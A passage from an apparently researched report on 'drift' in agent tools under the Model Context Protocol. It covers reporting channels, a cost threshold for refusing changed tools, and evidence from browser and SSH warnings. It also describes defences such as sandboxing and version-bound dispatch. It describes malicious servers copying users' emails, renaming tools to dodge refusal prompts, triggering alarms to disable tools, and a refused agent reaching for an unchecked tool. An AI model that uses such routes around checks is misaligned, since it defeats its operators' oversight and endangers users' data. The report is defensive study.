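| MCP registry moderation | Illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work | No |
| MCP security interest group | Security questions about the protocol | As a general question, but not as a public record of one tool |
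| ClawHub | Unsafe or misleading marketplace listings | Only if the change makes the listing misleading |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | No |
| The publisher's own issue tracker | Usually anything about the tool | Yes |

**CVE records.** Under the CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Updating a dependency alone never counts as one, even if the old version had a flaw. These rules exclude reworded error messages and most of the library changes that Corelight found.

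Some drift does qualify. The rules treat an undocumented or surprising default setting as a vulnerability if it affects security. This arguably covers the GitHub server's old default of making repositories public. The rules exclude general-purpose malicious code, but a product that someone has modified to make it malicious may qualify, as dforge-mcp might. Remote services are eligible too. If the organisation handling a request can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier.

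The supplier often gets the first chance to assign an identifier, but it can't block one by staying silent. If the flaw is already public and the responsible organisation refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists.

**Malicious-package databases.** *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) lists what the OpenSSF collection covers, including packages with names that imitate popular ones, and protestware, software that its developer has altered to make a political point. According to DevGuard's *OSSF Malicious Packages*, a package is malicious if installing or using it compromises the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system. postmark-mcp clearly meets this definition, but the converter does not. The converter is also a remote server, so it has no package to list.

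**The MCP registry.** The Model Context Protocol documentation tells users who want to report a malicious server to contact the package library first and then open an issue in the registry's GitHub repository with a title that begins "Abuse report:". The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* allows buggy servers, and even those with security vulnerabilities, to stay listed, and warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A publisher who disagrees with a removal can appeal by opening a GitHub issue.

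Two of the registry's rules come close to covering false declarations. The policy treats a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy and unrelated to the implementation. The MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* also forbid submitting data with the intent to mislead. A reporter can rarely show intent, and the registry holds no tool definitions, so neither rule helps much with a tool whose behaviour has changed.

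**The MCP security interest group** is the only channel in the table whose documents mention drift by name. It can discuss how MCP should treat changes after approval, and help someone who has filed a private report about one of the project's own repositories reach the right maintainer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Working groups and interest groups*, an interest group usually frames a problem and a working group then solves it. The group could therefore use the converter as an example in a proposal, but its charter doesn't provide for a public list of drifting tools.

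**ClawHub** is a marketplace for skills and plugins for the agent OpenClaw. Its *Moderation and Account Safety* invites reports of misleading metadata and of undeclared credentials or permissions. Moderators can hide a listing while they investigate and restore it if the report was wrong, and they can act against people who abuse the reporting system. If a plugin began to require a new permission without declaring it, a user could report the change even if it had done no harm. A new search ranking that the listing never described would probably fall outside the rules, which cover only unsafe content.

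The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, which are malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death or serious damage to property. An invoice lookup starting to count bank transfers is far too minor to qualify, and the lookup may not even be an AI system.

The duty to report serious incidents starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

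The contents list beside the European Commission's *Article 73* shows the monitoring and reporting duties in a separate chapter, which the amendment doesn't postpone. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, concludes that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. On that reading, the reporting duty has applied since August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

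The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for incident reports in September 2025, and it has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans. Most high-risk systems released before the new dates will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A dated record of changes could help settle whether the Act applies to them.

A separate duty covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, some of which agents call as tools. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that these providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The rule does not require them to report an unannounced model change that causes no serious harm.

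**The publisher's issue tracker** is usually the best place available to report a harmless but undeclared change. The publisher can answer there, and other users can add their own results. But the publisher can also close or delete the report, and many remote services have no public tracker. Even where one exists, a firm that approved the converter in March would have to look for the report, because nothing connects the issue to the approval stored in its host.

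## Should unexplained drift stop a tool from being called?

A firm that has reported a drifting tool and heard nothing back still has to decide whether its agent may call it. Refusing looks like the cautious choice, but a rule that refused every drifting tool would also block repairs and stop useful work over a reworded error message. Much depends on what the host knows when it decides, and it's easy to confuse three situations:

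- **The check could not run.** The server didn't return its tool list, a probe timed out or the monitor crashed. The host has learned nothing about the tool.
- **The check found a difference.** A fingerprint no longer matches, or an answer differs from the stored one. Nobody has looked into the reason yet.
- **The difference stayed unexplained after inquiry.** Someone repeated the test, ruled out causes on their own side and asked the publisher, and still has no account that matches the change.

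All drift is unexplained when a host first detects it. The host has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to call the tool, while an investigation can take days. A host programmed to refuse tools with unexplained drift will in practice refuse a tool whenever it detects a difference, unless it has a record of which differences someone has investigated and what they found.

### The argument for refusing

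The case for refusal has four premises:

1. The user's approval covered a particular behaviour.
2. If a tool has drifted and nobody has explained why, the user doesn't know that its present behaviour is the approved one.
3. A host should refuse anything that it doesn't know the user has permitted.
4. Refusing costs less than the harm to expect from going ahead.

The first three premises would be enough if the third were an absolute rule. It isn't, because the reason for refusing by default is that refusing usually does little harm. The fourth premise makes this explicit.

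**Approval covered a particular behaviour.** The best objection to this argument is that approval usually covers any equivalent version of a tool. The small firm approved an invoice lookup, not the exact code that ran in March, and nobody who approves a weather tool is thinking about the wording of its error messages. People also expect software updates, and many would be annoyed not to get them.

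This is right, but someone has to judge whether two versions are equivalent, and the answer depends on the user. For example, the GitHub server's new default matters only to agents that don't state whether a repository should be private. So approval covers a range of behaviour, but users almost never write that range down. If an operator has written it down, for example as a list of the addresses a tool may contact, the premise is much stronger, because a host can tell whether a change falls outside the range.

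Drift can also bring a tool closer to what the user approved, as the DBHub repair did for administrators who relied on its read-only mode.

**The tool's current behaviour may not be the behaviour that was approved.** Most drift is harmless, and confirmed malicious releases are very rare compared with ordinary changes, so one could reply that the user has good reason to think the tool is fine.

The premise is still true despite this objection, because the firm can judge a change probably harmless without knowing that it is harmless. But the premise isn't enough to justify refusal. Even when every check passes, the firm doesn't know that a remote server's behaviour has stayed the same, so if a lack of knowledge were enough, the host would have to refuse every remote tool. Drift matters because it makes harm more likely, and any sensible rule has to take into account how much more likely.

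Some kinds of drift are more likely than others to signal a takeover. Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a server's move to another host as a breaking release that needs fresh consent. This is reasonable, because the move could be a takeover and few users would be asked to consent again. Only 1.7% of servers in the registry had moved to another host. Asking for fresh consent after every rewritten description would affect about nine times as many servers.

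**A system should refuse whatever it does not know to be permitted.** Designers of secure computer systems have followed this principle, called fail-safe defaults, since the 1970s. Under it, a system denies access by default and grants it only under stated conditions, instead of allowing access by default and listing the exceptions.

The main reason is that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, so the designers soon find it. A mechanism that lists exceptions tends to fail by letting in someone who should stay out, which can go unnoticed for years.

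*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents. In the proposed operating system, an agent must declare before it starts which files, websites and tools it needs, and the system creates an interface only for those. It rejects calls that its analysis of the agent's code doesn't recognise, and it blocks or restricts an agent whose behaviour departs from its usual pattern. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such a system would refuse useful work.

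The objection is that refusing a call also has consequences. A file stays as it was when an operating system refuses to open it, but an agent in the middle of a job may already have changed things. If it has cancelled a patient's old appointment and the host then refuses the tool that books the new one, the patient has no appointment, which is worse than if the agent had never started. A refused agent may also look for another way to finish, such as using a tool that nobody has checked.

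A host can avoid some of this by checking all the tools before a job begins, but a tool can still change during the job. The principle therefore works better as a starting point than as an absolute rule. Even in AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues would let agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically, and would require a person to confirm payments, production changes and other actions that are hard to undo.

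**Refusing costs less than going ahead.** There are three serious objections here, and none has a complete reply.

Refusal can block security repairs. If the host refuses the repaired release of a local package, the firm must either keep the flawed version or do without the tool. With a remote server, the firm can't keep the old version, so it must do without the tool. A repair often comes with an explanation, and the refusal can end once someone has checked it. But publishers sometimes release a repair before they describe the flaw, to give users time to update before attackers learn about it. Until they describe the flaw, the repair looks exactly like unexplained drift. The publisher could announce a security repair and promise details by a certain date, but a thief with the publisher's password could post the same notice.

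Refusing to call a tool can also stop an urgent service. If a hospital pharmacist uses an agent to look up drug interactions at night, and the host refuses to call the lookup tool because an error message has changed, a patient may wait for medicine or receive it without the check. Refusing may then do as much harm as calling a faulty tool.

Finally, if an alarm automatically blocks a tool, anyone who can trigger the alarm can disable the tool. Someone between the host and the server can do this by blocking the traffic that the check needs. If a monitor checks the values in a tool's responses, someone who can add strange records to the tool's data may be able to trigger the alarm without touching the tool's code. Fingerprints of definitions are harder to abuse because the attacker would have to alter what the server sends. Automatic refusal is therefore riskier when it is based on response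 statistics than when it is based on a changed definition, even if both checks produce the same number of false alarms.

### When refusing is worth the cost

All of these objections depend on how likely harm is and how much each kind of mistake costs. It's possible to put them into one rule. Let p be the probability that a call would do harm, H the cost of that harm, and R the cost of refusing a tool that was sound. Calling the tool costs H if the call is bad, and refusing it costs R if the call was fine:

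```
expected cost of calling  = p × H
expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × R

refuse when  p × H > (1 − p) × R
that is, when  p > R / (R + H)
```

If a harmful call and a needless refusal would be equally bad, the host should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If the harmful call would be 99 times as bad, the host should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%.

The formula includes no loss from refusing a bad tool. Usually the work is still left undone, so refusing causes a loss of R whether or not the tool is bad. The host should then refuse when p is greater than R/H. When H is much larger than R, the two rules give almost the same answer.

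Estimating p takes more care, because an alarm can be wrong. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented except the false alarm rate of 7.7%, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues measured for SHIELD. Suppose one call in 1,000 is bad and the monitor detects 60% of bad calls. Out of 100,000 calls:

```
bad calls:    100      with an alarm: 60% of 100      = 60
sound calls:  99,900   with an alarm: 7.7% of 99,900  ≈ 7,692

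share of alarms that are right = 60 / (60 + 7,692) ≈ 0.8%
```

The host should sometimes refuse a call after an alarm, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false. If R is $5 and H is $10,000, perhaps because the tool makes payments, the dividing line is 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. The probability after an alarm is about 15 times that, so the host should refuse. If H is only $20, the dividing line is 5/25, or 20%, and the host should go ahead.

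The total costs over the 100,000 calls show how much is at stake:

| Policy | Total cost if H is $10,000 | Total cost if H is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Make every call | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Refuse after an alarm | About $438,000 | About $39,000 |
| Refuse every call | About $500,000 | About $500,000 |

For the payment tool, refusing after an alarm is the best of the three policies, but refusing every call is nearly as good, because the tool is so dangerous and its calls are so often bad that it is barely worth having, even with a monitor. For the cheap tool, refusing after an alarm costs nearly 20 times as much as having no monitor. Refusing would become worthwhile only if the monitor cut its false alarm rate to about 0.24% while still detecting 60% of bad calls.

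The same method gives a separate answer for each situation described at the start. A check that couldn't run leaves the host's probability at the original 0.1%, as long as the failure had an ordinary cause. For the last row, suppose, again with invented figures, that inquiry produces a convincing explanation for 90% of the alarms on sound calls but only 10% of those on bad ones.

| What the host knows | Probability that the call is bad | With R at $5, refuse if H is above |
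|---|---|---|
| The check ran and found nothing | 0.04% | About $11,500 |
| The check could not run | 0.1% | About $5,000 |
| The check found a difference | 0.8% | About $640 |
| The difference stayed unexplained after inquiry | 6.6% | About $71 |

On these numbers, a failed check justifies refusing only very dangerous calls. If the drift is still unexplained after a proper inquiry, that justifies refusing much more ordinary calls too. A single setting that makes every tool fail open or fail closed would therefore get many cases wrong.

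The last row depends heavily on honest publishers answering. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, and none explained them. If honest publishers explained only 10% of their changes, the same share as dishonest ones, silence would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.8%. So refusing tools after a failed inquiry works best where publishers routinely explain their changes, which they don't yet do. A firm also couldn't investigate nearly 7,700 false alarms one by one. It would have to group the alarms by tool and inquire once for each change.

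The least certain number in the example is the rate of one bad call in 1,000. Nobody has measured the real rate, and for most tools it's probably lower. If it were one in 100,000, an alarm would be right only about 0.008% of the time, and refusing would be worth it only if H were above about $64,000. On the other hand, bad calls include accidents, such as an agent publishing private code because a default has changed.

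The harm from calling the tool is also hard to estimate, partly because it often falls on other people. An operator that refuses an email tool bears the inconvenience itself, but when postmark-mcp copied emails to a stranger, it also harmed the people who had written or received them. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse tools too rarely.

A host could also require a more serious warning before blocking a call to a tool that can do little harm, and a less serious one for a dangerous tool. SHIELD has three settings for this threshold, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues report results only for the middle one. An operator who chose another setting would have no measured error rates to put into the formula.

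### How people have handled earlier refusals

The calculation also assumes that a refused call stays blocked. In most systems someone can override the refusal, and designers of other security systems have had to consider for decades whether people use such overrides wisely.

**SSH host keys.** SSH is a program for controlling another computer over a network. It stores a server's public key the first time a user connects, then checks on later visits that the key is the same. This is very close to storing a tool's fingerprint at approval. If the key has changed, OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, refuses to connect until the user deletes the old key from a file. The user is supposed to check first that the new key is genuine.

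Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, asked the support staff of two large organisations how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key after it changed. The organisations had several thousand computer-literate users between them, but the staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case from the past several years.

This is weaker evidence than a measured override rate, because Gutmann doesn't report how often the keys changed, and some users may have asked a colleague instead or given up on connecting. Still, it suggests that when a refusal interrupts people's work, they rarely make the inquiry it is meant to prompt. In nearly all cases the key had probably changed for an ordinary reason, so users who deleted the old one saw no bad result and had no reason to act differently the next time.

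SSH also shows how an attacker can avoid the refusal. Gutmann describes a program that intercepts a connection and makes the server appear to use a different version of the protocol, which has its own key. The user then sees the mild prompt for a new key instead of the serious warning for a changed one. A tool provider could do something similar by replacing `find_invoice` with `lookup_invoice`. A host that refuses changed tools but readily accepts new ones would then show an ordinary approval prompt.

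An important difference from SSH is that tool definitions change all the time, whereas a server's key normally changes only through reinstallation or planned replacement. People who approve tools would therefore see many more false alarms than SSH users do, and would probably take them less seriously.

Much better evidence comes from web browser warnings. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the browser warns the user if the certificate is invalid. It gives a different warning if the site is on a list of sites known for malware or phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords). Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what Chrome and Firefox users did after more than 25 million of these warnings in May and June 2013.

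| Warning | False alarms | Continued anyway in Firefox | Continued anyway in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | Almost none | About 10% | 18% for phishing, 23% for malware |
| Invalid certificate | Common | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the warnings that were nearly always right, so these figures refute the view that people ignore every warning. Users overrode certificate warnings more often, and in many cases they were right to, because the site was genuine and its owner had only made a mistake with the certificate. But people also click through on the rare occasion when there is an attack, so a high override rate shows that the refusal no longer protects them, not how often they make mistakes.

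In the payment example, the monitor raised an alarm on 60 of the 100 bad calls. If people overrode these alarms as often as Chrome users overrode certificate warnings in 2013, 42 of the 60 calls would go ahead.

Users in the study also showed signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common certificate error was an issuer that the browser didn't recognise. Users continued past 81.8% of these warnings, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, which were about a third as common. About half of the unrecognised-issuer warnings ended with the user clicking through within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. 1.7 seconds is too little time to investigate the cause of a change. Users clicked the link for further explanation on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

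Firefox users met the same kinds of certificate errors as Chrome users but continued less than half as often, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Firefox required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Users of Linux and of pre-release browser versions, who probably know more about computers, clicked through some warnings more often than other people. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that its administrators will treat drift alarms more carefully than the public treats browser warnings.

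Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The new version replaced technical terms with plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and reduced the unsafe one to a grey text link. After the release, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%.

Understanding hardly improved. In surveys with 7,537 responses, most people still couldn't identify the threat, whichever browser's warning text they read. Three years later, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) described both problems as unsolved in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field*.

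For a browser, this result is good enough, because leaving a suspicious website is usually safe and the user doesn't need to know why. It is less useful for drift, because someone has to decide whether the publisher's explanation matches the change, and a blue button doesn't help them decide. A well-designed warning might persuade more people to leave a drifting tool switched off, but it would also keep sound tools switched off.

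Removing false alarms at the source seems more promising. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) examined over 300 million certificate errors volunteered by Chrome users. Chrome was showing hundreds of millions of warnings a month when there was no attack. The researchers automatically traced two-thirds of the errors to a cause, and found that more than half came from the user's device or network, not from the website. A common cause was a wrong computer clock, which can make a valid certificate look expired.

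A problem on the host's own side can also cause a drift alarm. In Chen and colleagues' study, a change on the measuring machine made a file server look different. A host should therefore rule out problems on its own side before it refuses a tool. Acer and colleagues expected four such improvements to Chrome to replace about a quarter of certificate warnings. These included warnings that tell the user how to fix the actual problem.

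Google can't tell how common attacks are even from a dataset this large, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. If Google can't measure what share of certificate warnings are correct, a firm with a dozen tools has little hope of doing so for drift alarms. It will have to use a rough guess for p and check whether the decision changes when the guess is ten times higher or lower.

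**Waiting until warnings are rare.** Google's change to Chrome illustrates one way to introduce refusals carefully. Chrome now asks for permission before it opens a public website over an unencrypted connection. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced the change a year ahead. By then, 95–99% of page visits used encryption, up from 30–45% in 2015. Google had also tested the setting on a small share of users, and the median user saw less than one warning a week.

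Chrome's developers cut the number of warnings further by exempting private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where encryption is hard to set up and attacks are less likely. They also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome doesn't warn them about it again unless they go at least two weeks without visiting it.

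*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October that the warning setting was on for everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures don't show whether people respond sensibly to the warnings.

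Drift detectors are far from this level. At SHIELD's measured rate, an agent that made 100 honest calls a week would set off about eight false alarms. As Google did, an operator could start in shadow mode, remove the avoidable alarms, and only then let the detector refuse calls.

**Certificate revocation.** Web browsers provide the clearest precedent for what to do when a check can't run. A certificate authority, the organisation that issues certificates, sometimes has to cancel one early because someone has stolen its key. For many years browsers checked for this by asking the authority each time a user visited a website, but the authority's servers were sometimes slow or unreachable. If browsers had failed closed, refusing to load the page, one authority's breakdown would have cut people off from every website that used its certificates. Most browsers therefore failed open and loaded the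 page.

That made the check nearly useless against the attack it was meant for. Someone who can intercept a connection to a website can usually also block the browser's request to the certificate authority, and the browser then accepts the stolen certificate. In 2012, Chrome stopped making most of these checks and began relying on a list of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers in advance. The list covers only some revoked certificates, but an attacker can't make the check fail during the visit.

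A host can copy this by storing fingerprints locally and checking tools on a schedule, so it seldom has to choose between failing open and failing closed during a call. The comparison is less helpful for remote tools, because a provider can change one a minute after it passes a check. A day-old list of revoked certificates is still useful because revoked certificates stay revoked.

**HTTP public key pinning** was a web standard that let a website tell browsers to accept only certain keys for it, for a period that could last weeks. If the site presented any other key during that period, the browser refused to connect and gave the user no way to continue. The standard was meant to stop attackers who had obtained a false certificate.

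Few websites adopted key pinning, mainly because owners feared making mistakes. An owner who lost the pinned keys would lock out every returning visitor until the pins expired, with no way to remove the pins from visitors' browsers. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin their own key, which would keep locking out visitors after the owner recovered the site. Chrome removed the feature in 2019 and Firefox in 2020.

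This is strong evidence against refusals that nobody can lift, but it isn't an argument against pinning tools. The website set these pins and visitors suffered when the pins went wrong, whereas a host sets its own pin on a tool and can remove it in a minute. The feature's history also supports the objection that anyone who can trigger a refusal can disable a service.

None of these systems had to deal with agents that work unattended. When a browser blocks a page, the user is at the screen and can usually go elsewhere, and clicking through the warning exposes one user on one occasion. When a host blocks a tool and nobody is present, either the job waits until someone arrives or the agent tries another route. The administrator who finds the stalled job may then add a permanent exception, which lets every later call to that tool through without a check.

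## Responses between allowing and refusing a call

An operator has options between blocking a drifting tool and letting every call through. Each depends on something the host may lack, such as an attentive user or a copy of the tool's old version.

### Logging, warning and asking again

**Logging only** means that the host records the difference and makes the call anyway. It suits tools whose mistakes are easy to correct, and detectors whose false alarm rate is not yet known. Gupta's shadow mode is meant for such detectors. The log must contain enough detail to find and repair the affected work, and someone has to read it. Logging does little to protect a payment, because the money has gone by the time anyone sees the entry.

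A log can also mislead if it records a tolerated failure as a success. Metere's software has a strict version that refuses a server that fails its identity check, and a permissive version that only warns and lets the host proceed. The permissive version never reports the failed check as passed.

**A warning** needs someone to act on it during the work. If nobody is present, the host can warn the model instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this when a web page or tool result appears to contain hidden instructions. A model told that "this tool's answers changed yesterday" could check an important figure elsewhere. The main problem with warning people is fatigue, as already seen with browser warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes the same problem with permission prompts.

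**Asking for approval again** works only if the person can tell a bad call from a good one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each tester's session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

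Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Participants in an independent experiment did better, though not well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested ones (40%). Nearly all of them allowed a call to the airport, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of unrequested actions. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

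Those participants could at least read what the assistant was about to do, but when a tool has drifted, the prompt may look the same as before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a prompt for `find_invoice` shows a customer and a month even if the tool now does something different with them. A request for renewed approval should therefore show what changed, such as the old and new descriptions or the old and new answers to the same question.

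The host also shouldn't make a drifting tool's new behaviour the reference just because the user has repeatedly allowed calls to it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Automated review avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. However, it assesses the agent's intent, so it can miss drift when the agent sends an innocent request to a tool that has drifted.

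### Limiting what the tool can do

**Restricting a tool to reading** fails if the tool itself has to enforce the restriction. DBHub's read-only mode still allowed some writes in version 0.22.2. Giving the server a database account or access key without write permission is safer, because the restriction then holds whatever the server's code does. A read-only tool can still return false answers, and a remote provider still receives the customer's name in every question.

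**Running a tool in isolation** limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *My Credentials, Please* that a local server typically runs with all the file permissions of the person who started it, and approving a particular call doesn't narrow them. In the reference Git server, an attacker could get the agent to add a file from outside the repository, and a later request to show the changes would return the file's contents.

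Huang and colleagues tested suspected flaws of this kind in three steps. An attack without a sandbox had to reveal a planted secret, an ordinary call inside the sandbox had to work, and the same attack inside the sandbox had to fail. They confirmed 150 flaws this way. The results show that a tight sandbox can stop many real attacks without breaking the ordinary calls tested. The test can't measure what share of such flaws a sandbox contains, because it counted only those that the sandbox contained.

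Someone has to set up the sandbox correctly and keep it up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Isolation also doesn't help when a tool does harm through a permission it needs, as postmark-mcp did with its access to Postmark. A remote server runs on another machine, so the host has nothing to isolate.

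### Replacing the tool

**Returning to a recorded version** is possible only if that version is still available. A user can keep a copy of a local package and its dependencies, but the provider of a remote service may offer only the current version.

A host can keep the old definition of a remote tool, but this doesn't restore the old code. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and inputs when a workspace administrator approves it, and ignores later changes until an administrator publishes an update. If the server's code changes in the meantime, calls can fail, and neither users nor administrators receive a notice explaining why. In the OpenAI forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed complained that to users the app "simply stops working" after an update. The reply called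 this a known limitation.

The old version may also be worse. Going back to the earlier Git server would restore the flaw that let a caller overwrite files. A rollback can also change what waiting calls do. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, a model used the description in version 1.4 of the GitHub server to prepare a call that would create a repository. Before the host released the call, a routine deployment replaced every copy of the server with version 1.3. The address stayed the same, but every held call now requested a public repository. Operators who roll back should therefore cancel any waiting calls.

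**Switching to another provider** requires a second tool that someone has already approved and tested. This is easy for weather forecasts but probably impossible for the small firm's invoices, because only its accounting provider has the records. Switching also sends data to another company, and the new tool may interpret the same request differently, so the switch can cause as much disruption as the drift. If an attacker can trigger the alarm, automatic switching lets them push the host towards a weaker tool.

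### Tying a call to the version the model saw

A tool can change after the model has written a call but before the server runs it. In Kim and Kang's test with the hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol, a tool's default recipient changed while each of 12 calls was held. The server sent a notice of the change, but the host kept the calls as written. In six comparison runs, where the tool either stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls went to the intended recipient.

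The notice didn't help because an MCP call contains only the tool's name and arguments. Nothing in it identifies the version whose description the model read. Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, adds this information:

1. The operator registers each version of the tool in a signed record, which covers its definition, program file, configuration and the services it depends on.
2. When the host fetches the tool list, a gateway between the host and the servers supplies a signed credential identifying the version. The host stores this credential and hides it from the model.
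3. When the model writes a call, the host saves the call together with the credential. It may also name one successor, a particular other version that may run this call later.
4. When the host releases the call, the gateway sends it to the original version if that version is still in service.
5. If the operator is withdrawing the original, the successor may take over only after the original has finished all its work and retired. A temporary failure isn't enough.
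6. Immediately before the tool acts, a final check confirms that the running program is the one the gateway chose.

If no permitted version is available, the call stops. The agent then has to write a new call from the current description and get any approval the host requires. Nobody can add a new version to the permitted versions of a call that is already waiting, even if the new version is safe.

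A successor has to be suitable for the particular call, which the method expresses like this:

```
actual effects ⊆ S ⊆ C
```

C is the set of effects approved for the call. S is a deliberately broad set of effects the successor might have, derived from its source code. Suppose the model reads the GitHub server's version 1.4 description and asks for a repository named `project-x`, leaving out `private`. C then allows a private repository with that name. Version 1.3 would make the repository public, so its S includes an effect outside C, and version 1.3 can't be the successor. If the call includes `private: true`, version 1.3 is acceptable.

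Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies in a preregistered test, fixing the plan before they ran it. They prepared six calls under version 1.4, three of them with `private: true`, then retired that version and made version 1.3 available.

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without it completed | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
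| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Block the whole new release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve the whole new release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

The new method did what a careful person would have done. But the sample is tiny, because the six calls were only two different calls, each repeated three times. The test shows that the mechanism works for one changed default, but it does not measure how many waiting calls the mechanism would save in ordinary use.

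It also depends on people understanding the code. The computer can check that S fits inside C, but the result is only reliable if S includes everything the program might do. The basis for assuming so is a profile, a reviewed description of one part of a tool's code that states which arguments and effects the analysis covers. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and tried them on 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes. The other three, all from DBHub, had reorganised the relevant code and needed a person to review them.

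The profiles are narrow. The one for DBHub covers only a few forms of database command, and any other command needs the exact original version, a manual review or a new call. A customer of a closed remote service can't write a profile, because the method needs the source code and the cooperation of whoever runs the servers.

An agent can get part of the benefit with much less effort by explicitly setting important options, such as `private: true`. But this protects only the options it sets, and the call may still go to a different version of the tool from the one the model saw.

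Formation-consistent dispatch covers only the time between writing a call and running it. If the user approved a tool in March, the tool drifted in June, and the model writes a call in July, the call will run on the July version, as intended. A separate check is needed to detect that the user approved a different version.

### Choosing a response

An operator can choose among these responses by asking whether the action can be undone, how strong the evidence of drift is, and what would be lost by delaying. These questions replace the harm, probability and loss from refusal in the earlier threshold, because an operator rarely has reliable numbers for them. The table below is an untested proposal.

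| Can the action be undone? | Evidence of drift | If delay is cheap | If delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The check could not run | Retry the check, then log and proceed | Log and proceed |
| Yes | The check found a difference | Hold the call until someone has looked, or switch provider | Warn and proceed, with reading only or in isolation where possible |
| Yes | Still unexplained after inquiry | Refuse, or return to a safe recorded version | Switch provider, or proceed in isolation and check the results |
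| No | The check could not run | Wait until the check works | Ask a person who can verify the details independently |
| No | The check found a difference | Refuse until someone explains it | Use an approved substitute, or have a person do the job |
| No | Still unexplained after inquiry | Refuse | Refuse, and use the substitute or the person |

The strict rows may apply to few calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. The estimate comes from Claude's judgement of individual calls, so it can miss harm that develops over several steps. For example, a lookup is easy to repeat, but if it returns a wrong answer, the agent may rely on that answer and send a customer an angry letter. Disclosing private data also can't be undone, even when the call only reads it.

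Yan's experiment suggests that writing "ask a person" in every cell is a mistake, because it leaves each decision to the moment when the user is busiest. Another group of participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that these rules referred back to them.

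Here is how the table applies to four invented cases.

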